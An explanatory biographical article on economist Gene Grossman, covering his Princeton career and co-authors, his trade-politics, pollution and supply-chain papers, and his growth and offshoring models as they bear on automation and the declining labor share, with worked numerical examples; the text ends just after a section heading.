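# Gene Grossman: a trade and growth economist's work on technology, automation and the labor share

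## Education, career at Princeton and main collaborators

Gene M. Grossman (born 1955) is an American economist who holds the Jacob Viner chair in international economics at Princeton University. He works on international trade theory, economic growth and the politics of tariffs. He has written most of his best-known papers with Elhanan Helpman, an economist at Harvard.

Robots hardly figure in that work. Grossman comes up in discussions of automation because trade theorists were already studying a question that automation raises again, which is how the gain from a change in production is divided between people who live on wages and people who own capital. A firm can move a task, meaning one step of production such as entering insurance claims into a database, to workers in another country (offshoring) or to a machine or software (automation). The two look much alike to the clerk who used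 to do the task, and economists can study both with similar equations.

Grossman modeled offshoring and how technology and schooling shape wages and profits over decades. On automation itself, he has mostly reviewed and assessed other researchers' findings. He and the economist Ezra Oberfield surveyed explanations for the decline in workers' share of income, and he edited the volume *Robots and AI* (2022) with Lili Yan Ing. Princeton University's biography of him lists research interests including growth, the environment, trade politics, offshoring and supply chains, but not automation.

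### From Yale to the Viner chair

Grossman earned a bachelor's degree in economics at Yale in 1976 and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1980, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. His adviser at MIT was Jagdish Bhagwati, a leading trade theorist who later taught at Columbia. Grossman gives much of the credit for his choice of field to another teacher, T.N. Srinivasan. At a conference that friends and former students held for him in October 2022, he said that Srinivasan's doctoral course on trade had spurred his career (Princeton University, *A Joyous Gathering to Celebrate Gene Grossman's Many Contributions to International Economics*, 2022). At MIT he also attended Avinash Dixit's graduate class on growth theory, the other main subject of his later work.

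Princeton hired him as an assistant professor in 1980, straight from MIT, and he has stayed there since. He became an associate professor in 1985, a full professor in 1988 and the Viner professor in 1992. Dixit joined the Princeton faculty in 1981. In 1982 he and Grossman published a paper on trade and protection when production runs through several stages, and Grossman published another alone on tariff rules for goods assembled offshore. Grossman was thus studying cross-border production about 25 years before his well-known offshoring model.

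Grossman chaired the economics department from 2002 to 2005 and again from 2009 to 2014, and he directed Princeton's International Economics Section from 2000 to 2021. (The university's biography says he became director in 1999, apparently because it counts a year in which he was acting director of the International Finance Section.) The Canadian Economics Association gave him its Harry G. Johnson Prize in 1985. The Econometric Society elected him a fellow in 1992, as did the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1997. He later won two prizes for work on the world economy, the Kiel Institute's Bernhard Harms Prize in 2012 and the Onassis Prize for International Trade in 2015.

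### The co-authors

Since the late 1980s Grossman has written mostly with other people, usually on different subjects with different co-authors. He has worked with Helpman throughout. Their first joint article appeared in 1989. In 1991 they published the book *Innovation and Growth in the Global Economy* and their "quality ladder" models, in which growth comes from firms improving one another's products. In the 1990s they turned to the politics of trade, then to why firms buy some inputs from outside suppliers and make others themselves, and lately to supply chains. Grossman's page on RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists Helpman as a co-author of all but two of his working papers dated from 2017 to 2025.

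Grossman worked on offshoring with Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, a longtime Princeton colleague who is now at the University of Chicago. Their "Trading Tasks" (2008) contains the model that later writers on automation know best. Grossman and Helpman wrote papers with Oberfield and Thomas Sampson on long-run growth and on how income is divided between labor and capital. Grossman and Oberfield wrote the survey of the falling labor share.

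The pandemic delayed the conference for Grossman's 65th birthday until 2022, when about a hundred people attended. In a recorded message, Bhagwati placed him "indisputably among the most eminent" of the students he had taught in nearly half a century. Eduardo Morales, a younger trade economist at Princeton, described Grossman's efforts to turn people with similar interests into a community. At the daytime sessions, Pol Antràs of Harvard presented a network map of the economists Grossman had mentored, which is perhaps more telling than the praise expected at a birthday dinner.

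Grossman's own speech was largely about Helpman, who, he said, had taught him how to be a scholar. Helpman had several times turned down the chance to run Israel's central bank or be chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, because he preferred research. Grossman said that he too had never wanted to do anything else. He has consulted for the World Bank and several US government departments, but his permanent posts have all been at Princeton.

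### Lobbies, pollution and supply chains

Much of Grossman's reputation comes from work on subjects other than machines and wages. In *Protection For Sale*, his most influential paper on politics, Grossman and Helpman (1992) tried to explain why governments impose tariffs even though most economists think they cost a country more than they bring in. They treated trade policy as something that industries buy. In their model, each organized industry offers the government contributions that depend on the policy it gets. Politicians then choose the policies that maximize C + aW, where C is total contributions, W is voters' total welfare and a is the weight that politicians put on welfare. If a is small, industries can buy protection with small contributions. The model also gives a reason why a lobby might prefer a tariff to a more efficient transfer of income, such as a plain subsidy.

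The model, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1994, was precise enough to test. *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* found that the pattern of US protection in 1983 was consistent with its basic predictions. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) simulated a simpler setting in which a government responds to import surges with quotas, but only in organized industries. They argued that the standard test could give the same results there. If so, a good fit is weak evidence that politicians weigh contributions against welfare as the 1994 model assumes.

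Grossman wrote two papers on growth and pollution with Alan Krueger, a labor economist at Princeton. In the first, they examined the likely environmental effects of the North American Free Trade Agreement, which opponents feared would increase pollution in Mexico as its economy grew. In the broader second paper, *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1994), they found no evidence that environmental quality steadily declines as countries get richer. For most of their indicators, pollution rose at first and then fell, with the turning point usually coming before income reached $8,000 per person. This inverted U became known as the environmental Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that Simon Kuznets had proposed for inequality, and led to a very large literature. Some of the evidence has held up poorly, because the curve for several important air pollutants depends heavily on how researchers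 handle the data.

His recent papers are about supply chains and tend to complicate the case for popular policies. After the pandemic shortages, many governments wanted firms to find backup suppliers or bring production home. In *Supply Chain Resilience*, Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023) asked when firms would do too little of this without government intervention. In their model, each firm needs one critical input. It can buy the input abroad, where it is cheaper but the supply is more likely to fail, buy it at home, or pay to set up suppliers in both places.

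A firm's investment in backup suppliers can differ from what is best for the country for two reasons. A firm that keeps producing through a disruption benefits its customers by more than they pay, and because it ignores that extra benefit, it invests too little. But it also takes part of its crisis profit from rivals that are still producing, which leads it to invest too much. Under the form of demand that trade economists usually assume, the two effects cancel exactly, but a subsidy for backup suppliers is still worthwhile if the government cannot otherwise correct for firms charging more than their costs. If buyers instead become more sensitive to price as prices rise, which is also plausible, the second effect is stronger. The government may then want to discourage backup suppliers, and may even want to favor sourcing abroad.

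The supply chain in that paper has only one link. In *Optimal Resilience in Multitier Supply Chains*, Grossman, Helpman and Sabal (2024) allowed for any number of tiers, so a firm's precautions also protect its customers and suppliers. In the working-paper version, *Resilience in Vertical Supply Chains*, they showed that when a government cannot subsidize the transactions themselves, it should support resilience more upstream than downstream, provided buyers' bargaining power does not grow along the chain.

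The average US tariff on Chinese goods rose from 2.7 percent at the end of 2017 to 17.1 percent two years later, hitting firms that had built their supply chains expecting nearly free trade. In *When Tariffs Disrupt Global Supply Chains*, Grossman, Helpman and Redding (2024) modeled the effects of such a surprise. A small tariff makes looking for another foreign supplier less attractive to a buyer, so the existing supplier can bargain for a higher price, and the country that imposed the tariff pays more for its imports. A large enough tariff makes firms drop their least productive suppliers and search for new ones in other countries, which costs money and often leads them to a more expensive source. In the model fitted to the American case, the prices the US paid China improved slightly, but the costs of searching and switching were larger, leaving a net loss of 0.12 percent of GDP.

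Most recently, Becko, Grossman and Helpman (2025), in *Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment*, added a political motive to standard tariff theory. To win allies, a great power may offer low tariffs to small countries that side with it and charge the rest more. They used United Nations votes to gauge how hard it is for each country to take sides. If the US were the only great power and had to offer its allies free trade, its best tariff on everyone else would be more than twice what it would be if it did not care about allies. With China as a rival, tariffs are about 31 percent higher than they would be without the political motive. The size of these numbers depends on how well UN votes and military budgets, which were not designed for this purpose, measure what an ally is worth.

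### The arithmetic of income shares

Grossman's work on automation uses the term "labor share", which is the fraction of national income paid to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. If the labor share is 60 percent, the other 40 percent goes to the owners of capital in the simplest models, which have no monopoly profits. A falling labor share means that wages are growing more slowly than national income, though they may still be rising.

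Technical progress in such a model can be capital-augmenting, which makes each machine count as more machines, or labor-augmenting, which makes each worker count as more workers. A loom that runs twice as fast, for example, counts as two old looms. Economists therefore measure capital and labor in "effective" units, the number of machines or workers multiplied by how much each one counts for. The division of income depends on effective capital per effective worker, which we can call k.

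How a change in k affects the shares depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ: how readily firms replace labor with capital when their relative cost changes. Formally, it is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labor when wages go up by one percent relative to the cost of capital. If σ is above one, firms swap the two easily. Below one, they are hard to swap, as when every truck needs a driver. If σ is constant and competition makes firms pay each worker and each machine what the last one adds to output, then

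capital income ÷ labor income = b × k^((σ − 1)/σ)

where b is a constant. When σ equals one the exponent is zero, and the shares never move, whatever happens to k. When σ is anything else, they stay put only if k does. That matters for balanced growth, a path on which output and capital grow at constant rates and income shares stay constant. For a long time economists took such a path to be a fair description of the American economy, and they built their growth models to produce one.

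Suppose that σ is 0.5, the labor share is 60 percent, and better machines double k. The exponent is (0.5 − 1)/0.5, or −1, so doubling k halves the ratio of capital income to labor income, from 40 to 60 to 20 to 60. Workers then get 60 of every 80 dollars of income, or 75 percent.

The labor share has gone up because machines have become plentiful and the workers needed to run them have not. If the effective supply of labor stays the same, output in this example rises by 25 percent and wages by about 56 percent, while the total income of capital owners falls by more than a fifth, even though their machines do twice as much. With σ at 2, the same doubling would have lowered the labor share to about 51 percent. The direction of the change therefore depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one. If it is below one, better machines alone cannot explain a falling labor share in this framework.

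## Two earlier models: growth through innovation and the offshoring of tasks

The arithmetic of income shares takes technical progress as given. In the late 1980s, Grossman and Helpman studied where that progress comes from. About twenty years later, Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg modeled how wages change when better communications make it cheaper to move tasks abroad. Neither model includes machines that replace workers, but economists who study automation still use the models' ideas that firms do research to earn profits and that they give each task to whoever can do it most cheaply.

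### Growth on a quality ladder

Grossman and Helpman's *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (1989) presents a theory in which growth comes from repeated improvements to products, as when the compact disc player replaced the record player. In earlier models, firms improved one product at a time, or a single inventor improved every product at once. Grossman and Helpman let separate research races proceed for all products simultaneously. The journal version came out in 1991, the same year as their book *Innovation and Growth in the Global Economy*, which presents the model alongside another where growth comes from new kinds of products, and uses both to study trade.

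The economy in the model has a fixed and very large number of products. Each product comes in a series of versions, each λ times as good as the one before, where λ is greater than one. Labor is the only input, and a unit of any version takes the same amount of labor to make. At any moment one firm, the leader, can make the best version of a product, and a rival can make the version one step down.

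Consumers buy the version that gives them the most quality per dollar, so the leader can charge just under λ times its labor cost without losing them to the rival. If λ is 1.25, the price is 25 percent above cost and a fifth of the leader's revenue is profit.

Other firms hire researchers to try to win that profit. The more a firm spends on research, the more likely it is to find the next version in any given month, but success is never certain. If it succeeds, it becomes the leader and the old leader's profits end. In the basic model, leaders do no research, because getting two steps ahead would add less to their profits than a newcomer gains by taking over.

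Firms enter the race until the cost of research equals the value of winning. Write v for that value, π for a leader's yearly profit, ρ for the interest rate and ι for the expected number of successes per product per year. In the long run

π/v = ρ + ι

Investors in a leading firm want the interest rate plus compensation for the chance that a newcomer wipes out their shares. Researchers and production workers also come from the same labor force, L. Together the two conditions give

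ι = (1 − 1/λ) × L/a − ρ/λ

where a is the number of researchers it takes to produce one success a year on average. Successes come at random, but with so many products the luck averages out, and consumption, adjusted for quality, grows at the steady rate ι × ln λ. With λ at 1.25 and one success per product every ten years, that is 0.1 × 0.223, or about 2.2 percent a year.

The model explains why growth should respond to incentives. Cheaper research, larger steps and a larger labor force all speed it up. The model also explains why firms might do too little research or too much. A new version benefits consumers and later inventors, who start from a higher step, and the firm that found it cannot charge for all of these benefits. But part of what the firm earns is profit taken from the old leader. Grossman and Helpman found that firms do too much research when steps are very small or very large,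 and too little in between. In the alternative model, where research creates new kinds of products, firms always do too little, although the two models otherwise have the same equations in their simplest form.

With the numbers above and an interest rate of 5 percent, the formulas give a best rate of success almost five times the market rate, and growth of over 10 percent a year. Results this high are a good reason not to use so simple a model to set research budgets.

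An extended version of the model has skilled and unskilled workers and a sector whose product never improves. More skilled workers speed up growth because research needs them. If only the unchanging sector employs unskilled workers, alongside some skilled ones, the effect of more unskilled workers depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two groups in that sector. If it is above one, the influx frees skilled workers for research and growth speeds up. If it is below one, the unchanging sector expands and draws skilled workers away from research, so growth slows down.

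No technology in the model can do a worker's job, which is an important omission for the study of automation. A new version of a product ruins the firm that led the market with the old one, but that firm's employees can make the new version, or something else, at the same wage. Each hour of work yields more quality than before, so progress is in effect labor-augmenting, and the split of income between wages and profits stays constant in the long run. Grossman and Helpman pointed out that the products could equally be components of a single final good. That brings the model closer to describing machinery, but a better component still does not take over a worker's task.

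### Wages when tasks move abroad

By the early 2000s firms were sending tasks abroad on a scale that worried many office workers. Imported inputs had risen from 7 percent of all inputs in America's goods-producing industries in 1972 to 18 percent in 2000, and there were reports of workers in India reading X-rays and preparing tax forms for Americans. In *Trading Tasks* (2006), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008, Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg identified an effect of offshoring that helps people in rich countries who do the same work, even though it had seemed obvious that offshoring would hurt them.

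In the model, making any good requires many low-skilled tasks and many high-skilled ones. At first, only low-skilled tasks can be offshored. They are numbered from 0 to 1, from easiest to hardest to offshore. Work on task i that takes an hour at home takes βt(i) hours abroad, where t(i) rises with i. Data entry might come early in the order, and a task that needs constant contact with the boss much later. β stands for the general state of communications. When the internet improves, β falls and every task becomes cheaper to offshore by the same percentage.

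If w is the low-skilled wage at home and w\* the wage abroad, firms offshore tasks up to a marginal task I, where the saving runs out:

w = βt(I)w\*

Every task before I costs less abroad than at home. The average cost of the whole set of low-skilled tasks is therefore not w but Ωw, where

Ω = (1 − I) + ∫₀ᴵ t(i)di / t(I)

The first part is the fraction of tasks still done at home, and the integral divided by t(I) is the cost of the offshored tasks, measured in home wages. Ω equals one when no tasks are offshored and falls as offshoring grows.

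Now let β fall. Differentiating the conditions that firms break even and that everyone has a job gives the change in the low-skilled wage:

% change in w = −(% change in Ω) + μ₁ × (% change in p) − μ₂ × dI/(1 − I)

Here p is the relative price of goods that use a lot of low-skilled labor, and μ₁ and μ₂ depend on the kind of economy. The terms are, in order, the productivity effect, the relative-price effect and the labor-supply effect.

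The productivity effect is the surprising one, because it benefits the workers whose tasks are moving abroad. When β falls a little, nearly all of the savings come from tasks that were already abroad, since the tasks that now move cost almost the same in either place. These savings are largest, relative to total costs, in industries that use a lot of low-skilled labor. Those industries expand, look for more workers for the low-skilled tasks that remain at home, and bid up the low-skilled wage until the extra profit is gone.

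A small country that sells at fixed world prices, and goes on making both kinds of goods, shows this effect alone. Competition there fixes Ωw, the amount firms can afford to pay for a full set of low-skilled tasks, so w has to rise in proportion as Ω falls. Suppose that t(i) = 1 + i. The integral is then I + I²/2. With a fifth of tasks abroad,

Ω = 0.8 + 0.22/1.2 = 0.983

and with two-fifths abroad,

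Ω = 0.6 + 0.48/1.4 = 0.943

The low-skilled wage rises by 0.983/0.943 − 1, or about 4.3 percent, and high-skilled wages do not change. This requires β to fall by roughly 11 percent. Moving the first fifth of tasks abroad raised the low-skilled wage by only 1.7 percent, because few tasks were already abroad to yield savings.

Cheaper immigration also brings in foreign labor, but it would not have the same result. Immigrants earn the home wage, so they keep the gain from a cheaper move. The gain from cheaper offshoring goes first to domestic firms, and competition then passes it on to domestic workers.

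### When workers lose

Offshoring by a large country also changes the prices of goods. The country produces more of the goods that use a lot of low-skilled labor, so their relative price falls, which pulls down the low-skilled wage. Suppose that low-skilled tasks make up 60 percent of costs in one industry and 30 percent in the other, and that workers spend half their income on each good. By the model's formulas, a fall of about 2.3 percent in the relative price of the labor-intensive good is enough to cancel a 4.3 percent wage gain.

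The labor-supply effect comes from the workers whose tasks have left and who need something else to do. In the small country above, the labor-intensive industry absorbs them without any fall in wages. A country that makes only one good has no such outlet, and firms will fit more workers into the remaining low-skilled tasks only at a lower wage. If θ is the share of low-skilled tasks in costs, and ε is how readily firms substitute low-skilled for high-skilled tasks, the labor-supply effect equals

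−((1 − θ)/ε) × dI/(1 − I)

With the same t(i) as before, θ at one half and ε at one, moving from a fifth to two-fifths of tasks abroad now lowers the low-skilled wage by almost 10 percent. A further fall in β would raise that wage only if ε were above 4 when a fifth of tasks are abroad, or above 3 when two-fifths are. High-skilled workers gain in either case.

Offshoring the first task always lowers the wage in such a country, since firms have no previously offshored tasks to save on. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg showed that a large enough fall in β can leave low-skilled workers better off than they would be without offshoring, but only for some technologies.

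The productivity effect also depends on β falling for every task at once. Better scanners make it cheaper to send paperwork abroad but don't lower the costs of a call center that is already there. If most improvements allow new tasks to be offshored without making the old ones cheaper, the productivity effect is weak. The effect on wages depends on which industry gets the savings. In the small country, if only the skill-intensive industry can offshore its low-skilled tasks, cheaper offshoring lowers the low-skilled wage and raises the high-skilled one.

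Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg called the small country a teaching device, since the internet reached all rich countries at about the same time, so world prices could hardly have stayed fixed. They could not measure the three effects because trade statistics recorded the full value of goods crossing a border, not the value each country had added. The paper is best read as showing that offshoring can raise the wages of the workers it competes with, which many people had thought impossible.

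### From foreign workers to machines

Ten years before "Trading Tasks" appeared in print, the economist Joseph Zeira published a model in which firms could make each of many products with either labor or capital. Growth came from inventions that moved products from labor to capital. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, trace the task model of automation back to Zeira and connect it with the literature on offshoring. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, lists both Zeira's paper and "Trading Tasks" among the works behind the version of the model that he and Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, have developed.

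In that version, firms assign each task to the cheapest worker or machine that can do it. When a machine takes over a task, demand for workers falls because they have fewer tasks left to do (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so output grows, which raises the demand for labor in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). These two effects resemble, but do not exactly match, the labor-supply and productivity effects in "Trading Tasks".

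The example in "Trading Tasks" is easy to rework with machines in place of foreign workers, though none of these papers does so. The tasks are then ordered by how hard they are to automate, and w\* is the cost of renting a machine. If firms can rent any number of machines at that price, the wage equations stay the same, and the low-skilled wage in the small country still rises by 4.3 percent.

The division of income does change. In the example, firms pay foreign workers about 23 cents for every dollar of low-skilled wages at home when a fifth of tasks are abroad, and 57 cents when two-fifths are. The labor share stays at 100 percent because the example has no capital and foreign workers' pay is not part of the home country's national income. If the same money went to people at home who own machines, it would count as national income, and the labor share would fall while wages rose.

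The savings also come from different tasks. Restrepo distinguishes automation from improvements to machines in tasks they already do, which displace nobody. A fall in β combines the counterparts of both, because it moves new tasks offshore and makes the tasks already there cheaper. For a small fall, the whole productivity effect comes from the tasks already offshore. The productivity effect of automation in Restrepo's sense has to come from the newly automated tasks, so if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, there is little gain to offset the lost work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies, and self-checkout at a supermarket is a plausible example.

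This model also allows automation to lower the labor share when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below one. In the simpler arithmetic of income shares, better machines raise the labor share in that case. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, showed that giving machines additional tasks always lowers the labor share and can lower wages. In Restrepo's version with many industries, the labor share always falls in the firms and industries that automate, whatever the elasticity. He found it harder to tell whether the labor share rises or falls in the whole economy, because wages change and business moves between firms and industries.

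The effect of automation on wages depends heavily on the supply of machines. In a simple example, an economy has as many machines as workers, a machine is exactly as productive as a person at any task it can do, and every task gets the same share of spending. At first machines can do a fifth of the tasks, and the labor share is 80 percent. An invention then lets them do two-fifths, and the labor share drops to 60 percent. If the number of machines stays the same, output rises by 19 percent, but wages fall by 11 percent and machine owners' income more than doubles.

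Returns that high lead firms to build more machines. When the income from each machine has fallen back to its old level, there are about four times as many machines, and wages are 59 percent higher than before the invention. The labor share is still 60 percent. This assumes that the extra machines do not lead firms to automate more tasks. The foreign labor force cannot grow this way in response to higher demand. In the long run, automation may therefore be better for wages than offshoring, even though it shifts more of the country's income to owners of capital.

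That recovery has a general basis. Restrepo shows that automation must raise average wages if markets are competitive, production has constant returns to scale and the supply of capital is fully elastic. But even when the average rises, a group's real wages can fall if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the savings from automation are small. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, and found that when a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by about 12 percent relative to other groups. This comparison leaves out any effect automation had on the wages of all groups alike.

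Workers can also gain tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argued that new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines always raise the labor share and the demand for labor. "Trading Tasks" has a fixed list of tasks, so it does not include this effect.

Whether automation outpaces the creation of new tasks depends partly on what researchers choose to work on, and they seek profit, like the inventors in the quality-ladder model. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) studied an economy where innovation can either automate old tasks or create new ones. Automation lowers the cost of producing with labor, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to invent tasks for people. The economy can therefore settle on a balanced growth path where both kinds of innovation continue. But if capital is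 cheap enough relative to labor in the long run, firms end up automating every task.

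## Growth, schooling and factor shares: two papers with Helpman, Oberfield and Sampson

From 1947 to 2013, the price of American capital goods relative to consumer goods fell by 2 percent a year, to about a quarter of its initial level. The price of equipment alone fell by 3.8 percent a year. Yet for most of that period workers' share of national income hardly moved. In *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* (2017), Grossman, Helpman, Oberfield and Thomas Sampson of the London School of Economics tried to explain how both could be true.

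### Uzawa's theorem

The stable share is a puzzle because of a theorem that Hirofumi Uzawa published in 1961. The theorem applies to an economy that makes its output from capital and labor, where doubling both doubles output and the population grows at a constant rate. Such an economy can have balanced growth with constant income shares only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, σ, is exactly one or there is no capital-augmenting progress.

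The reasoning is short. On a balanced path people invest a constant fraction of output, so the value of all machines grows as fast as output. If machines are getting cheaper, their number has to grow faster than that:

growth of machines = growth of output + rate at which machines get cheaper

When σ is not one, income shares stay constant only if effective capital and effective labor grow at the same rate, and output then grows at that rate too:

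growth of output = growth of machines + rate at which each machine improves

Both equations can hold only if the two rates of progress add up to zero. Grossman and colleagues write γₖ for this sum, the total rate of capital-augmenting progress. Halving the price of a machine has the same effect here as doubling what it does.

Falling prices suggest that γₖ is positive, and most estimates put σ below one. The economist Robert Chirinko reviewed many of these estimates in 2008 and thought the evidence pointed to a value between 0.4 and 0.6. If σ is 0.5 and effective capital per effective worker grows by 2 percent a year, a labor share of 65 percent would rise to 83 percent in 50 years. But the actual American share was very stable from 1945 to about 2000, and then it fell.

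Acemoglu suggested in 2003 that firms choose which kind of technology to develop, and that in the long run they develop only the labor-augmenting kind. That would satisfy the theorem, but it is hard to reconcile with decades of falling capital prices.

### Schooling as the balancing force

Average schooling in the United States also rose for more than a century. Grossman and colleagues proved that if education enters the model in the usual way, it cannot reconcile the two equations, even if it increases the effective supply of labor fast enough to keep up with capital. Most growth models combine schooling and raw labor into a single quantity, human capital, so that an educated worker might count as two uneducated ones. Uzawa's argument then applies to human capital just as it did to labor. If human capital grows as fast as effective capital, so does output, and the two equations still conflict.

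Schooling has to change how much capital firms want to use with each worker. Write Fₖ, Fₗ and Fₛ for the extra output from a little more capital, raw labor and schooling. Balanced growth then requires

(1 − σ)γₖ = σ × (Fₗ/Fₖ) × ∂(Fₛ/Fₗ)/∂K × ds/dt

where K is the number of machines and ds/dt is the speed at which schooling rises. With σ below one and γₖ positive, the left side is positive. If schooling is rising, more machines must therefore raise the value of schooling by a larger percentage than they raise the value of raw labor. This is capital-skill complementarity. In the usual treatment of human capital, Fₛ/Fₗ does not depend on the number of machines, so the right side is zero.

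The condition makes balanced growth possible but does not guarantee it. For that, the authors needed a particular class of production functions:

F(AK, BL, s) = F̃[D(s)^a × AK, D(s)^(−b) × BL]

L is the amount of labor, and A and B are the levels of technology that turn machines and workers into effective units. D(s) is the fraction of people's time left for production when schooling is s, so it falls as schooling rises. F̃ can be any function with constant returns to scale and an elasticity of substitution below one, and a and b are positive constants. As people study more, D(s)^a shrinks and D(s)^(−b) grows, so firms want more capital per worker at the same wages and capital costs.

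In one simple example from this class, every worker supplies both brains and brawn. Schooling improves brains, which work with machines on one task, and neither brains nor machines can easily replace the other. Brawn does a second task, which always earns the same fraction of income, a/(a + b). When machines become plentiful, brains become more valuable relative to brawn, so workers gain more from studying longer.

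Better or cheaper machines on their own would lower the capital share, because σ is below one. They also raise the return to schooling, and the additional schooling raises the demand for capital. For functions in this class, the two forces cancel exactly. The capital share θ stays at (b − 1)/(a + b − 1), and output grows at the rate

n + γₗ + ((b − 1)/a) × γₖ

where n is population growth and γₗ is the rate of labor-augmenting progress. If the capital share is 35 percent, (b − 1)/a is 0.54, and capital-augmenting progress of 2 percent a year adds about 1.1 percent a year to growth.

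This result would matter less if it took a central planner to choose the right amount of schooling, so Grossman and colleagues built two models of market economies in which people choose that amount by pursuing their own incomes. In one, everybody decides what fraction of their life to spend in school before starting work. In the other, some people train as managers, who make teams of workers and their equipment more productive. As capital accumulates, managers' pay rises relative to workers' pay, so more of the next generation train as managers, until the two groups again earn the same over a lifetime.

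Grossman and his coauthors also proved that essentially no other kind of production function gives balanced growth in this setting. They acknowledged that this is a knife-edge condition and fairly compared it with the restrictions that growth theorists already place on people's preferences. Still, the paper gives stronger evidence that schooling could have kept growth balanced than that it actually did so.

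### From slower growth to a smaller labor share

People in those two economies live only for an instant, so interest rates don't affect how long they study. The capital share depends only on a and b, not on the pace of technical change. A model like that cannot explain why the labor share fell after 2000.

The first working-paper version of the Uzawa paper (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2016) also included a model with longer lives and overlapping generations, where the pace of progress does affect factor shares. The four economists developed that idea in another working paper, *The Productivity Slowdown and the Declining Labor Share* (2017), and then in the article that replaced it, *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares* (2021). The article keeps the same class of production functions but measures schooling by h, the years of study a worker has accumulated, with e^(−h) in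 place of D(s). In the model, people are born and die at constant rates. They study full time until they reach a target level of education, which rises over time, and then study part time to keep up with it.

The target is the point at which another year of study is just worth the wages lost:

percentage gain in wages from another year = interest rate + yearly risk of death − yearly growth of wages at a given level of schooling

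When technical progress slows, people expect their incomes to grow more slowly, so they have less reason to borrow against the future, and the interest rate falls. In the long run it equals ρ + ηg, where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of income per person, and η measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Grossman and his coauthors assumed, in line with most estimates, that η is above one. The interest rate then falls by more than wage growth does, so people accept a smaller gain from another year of study, and they study more than they would have at the same level of technology without the slowdown. When workers are more educated, firms want more capital relative to labor, and with σ below one, income from capital rises relative to income from work.

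The formula for the long-run capital share θ is

θ/(1 − θ) = (b − λ)/a − [(η − 1)g + ρ + ν − λ]/(a − γₖ)

where λ is the birth rate and ν the death rate. Slower progress of either kind, capital-augmenting or labor-augmenting, raises θ and lowers the labor share, which here includes the return to education.

The 2017 working paper fitted the model to US data from the early postwar decades. In the fitted model, a slowdown of one percentage point in the growth of income per person accounted for between half and all of the five- or six-point fall in the US labor share.

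An example using the formula shows where such a range comes from. Suppose the labor share starts at 65 percent, capital-augmenting progress is 2 percent a year, and people born 15 years later stay in school one year longer. In the model, the parameter a must then be 0.32. If slower labor-augmenting progress lowers income growth by one percentage point, the labor share falls to 63.6 percent when η is 2 and to 61 percent when η is 4. The elasticity σ has to be below one but does not appear in the formula. The result depends far more on η, which economists have had trouble estimating precisely.

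The slowdown was the main subject of the working paper but takes up only a small part of the published article. A 2020 draft by Grossman and colleagues already had the new title and a note that the focus had changed substantially. The calibration went into an online appendix, and a footnote in the article reports only that a one-point slowdown in labor productivity growth raises the capital share by "several percentage points". Grossman and his coauthors now called the slowdown a possible partial explanation.

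The article gives more prominence to a bias in estimates of σ. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman had found that the labor share fell more in countries where capital goods became cheaper faster, and they inferred that σ is above one. But if cheaper capital also leads people to study more, part of the fall in the labor share comes from schooling. An estimate that ignores schooling then attributes too much of the fall to substitution and overstates σ. This correction matters whether or not the slowdown explains much, because the sign of so many results depends on whether σ is above or below one.

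### Assumptions and objections

The argument about the slowdown depends on several assumptions. If η were below one, slower labor-augmenting progress would raise the labor share. If capital did not favor schooling over raw labor, education would no longer be linked to income shares. Grossman and his coauthors wrote that the most pressing need was for estimates of how strongly capital and schooling complement each other in the economy as a whole.

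The interest rate must also be free to fall. Among industries or regions that share one national interest rate, the relationship reverses, and those with faster progress have higher capital shares. The theory could therefore be correct and a comparison across industries would still seem to contradict it. Evidence over time is more useful, and Grossman and colleagues pointed to work by Matthieu Charpe, Slim Bridji and Peter McAdam, who found that in the United States, Britain and France since the late 1800s, long cycles in the labor share moved with growth in income per person.

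The timing fits the theory less well, because American productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973 but the labor share did not fall much until around 2000. The theory compares long-run paths, so the delay does not refute it but makes it hard to show that the slowdown caused the fall.

The most detailed published criticism concerns the production function. Casey and Horii (2022), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem and Capital-Augmenting Technological Change*, credited the Uzawa paper with the first possible solution to the puzzle, but read it as a special case of the theorem, not an exception to it. In the formula, rising schooling shrinks D(s)^a, the term that multiplies capital, exactly as fast as technology improves capital. In that sense, they wrote, capital productivity does not grow overall. They also noted that schooling has to enter in exactly this form, and that nobody had yet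 tested it against data.

The 2021 article had already answered a similar reading. Schooling appears in two places in the function, so looking only at the term next to capital is misleading. The same function can be written with schooling attached only to labor, as in the example of brains and brawn, which shows that more schooling makes an additional machine more productive. Both sides are right about the algebra. The reply shows that education does not make machines worse, but an exact offset is still needed.

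Casey and Horii instead add a third input, such as land or energy, which the standard model leaves out. By one estimate, natural resources receive about 8 percent of American income. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and one such input is exactly one, growth can be balanced while capital improves and σ between capital and labor stays below one. Their model doesn't require schooling to rise, but it does require firms to direct research toward the right mix of technologies. It replaces one special condition with another and is no closer to describing automation.

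### Jones and Liu's answer: automation against better machines

In Grossman's models, cheaper or better capital changes the return to schooling rather than taking over specific tasks from workers. The 2021 article mentions robots only near the end, where Grossman and his coauthors observed that skilled workers operate automated equipment, while less-skilled workers are replaced by it. They expected robots to affect how income is divided among skill groups but did not model this.

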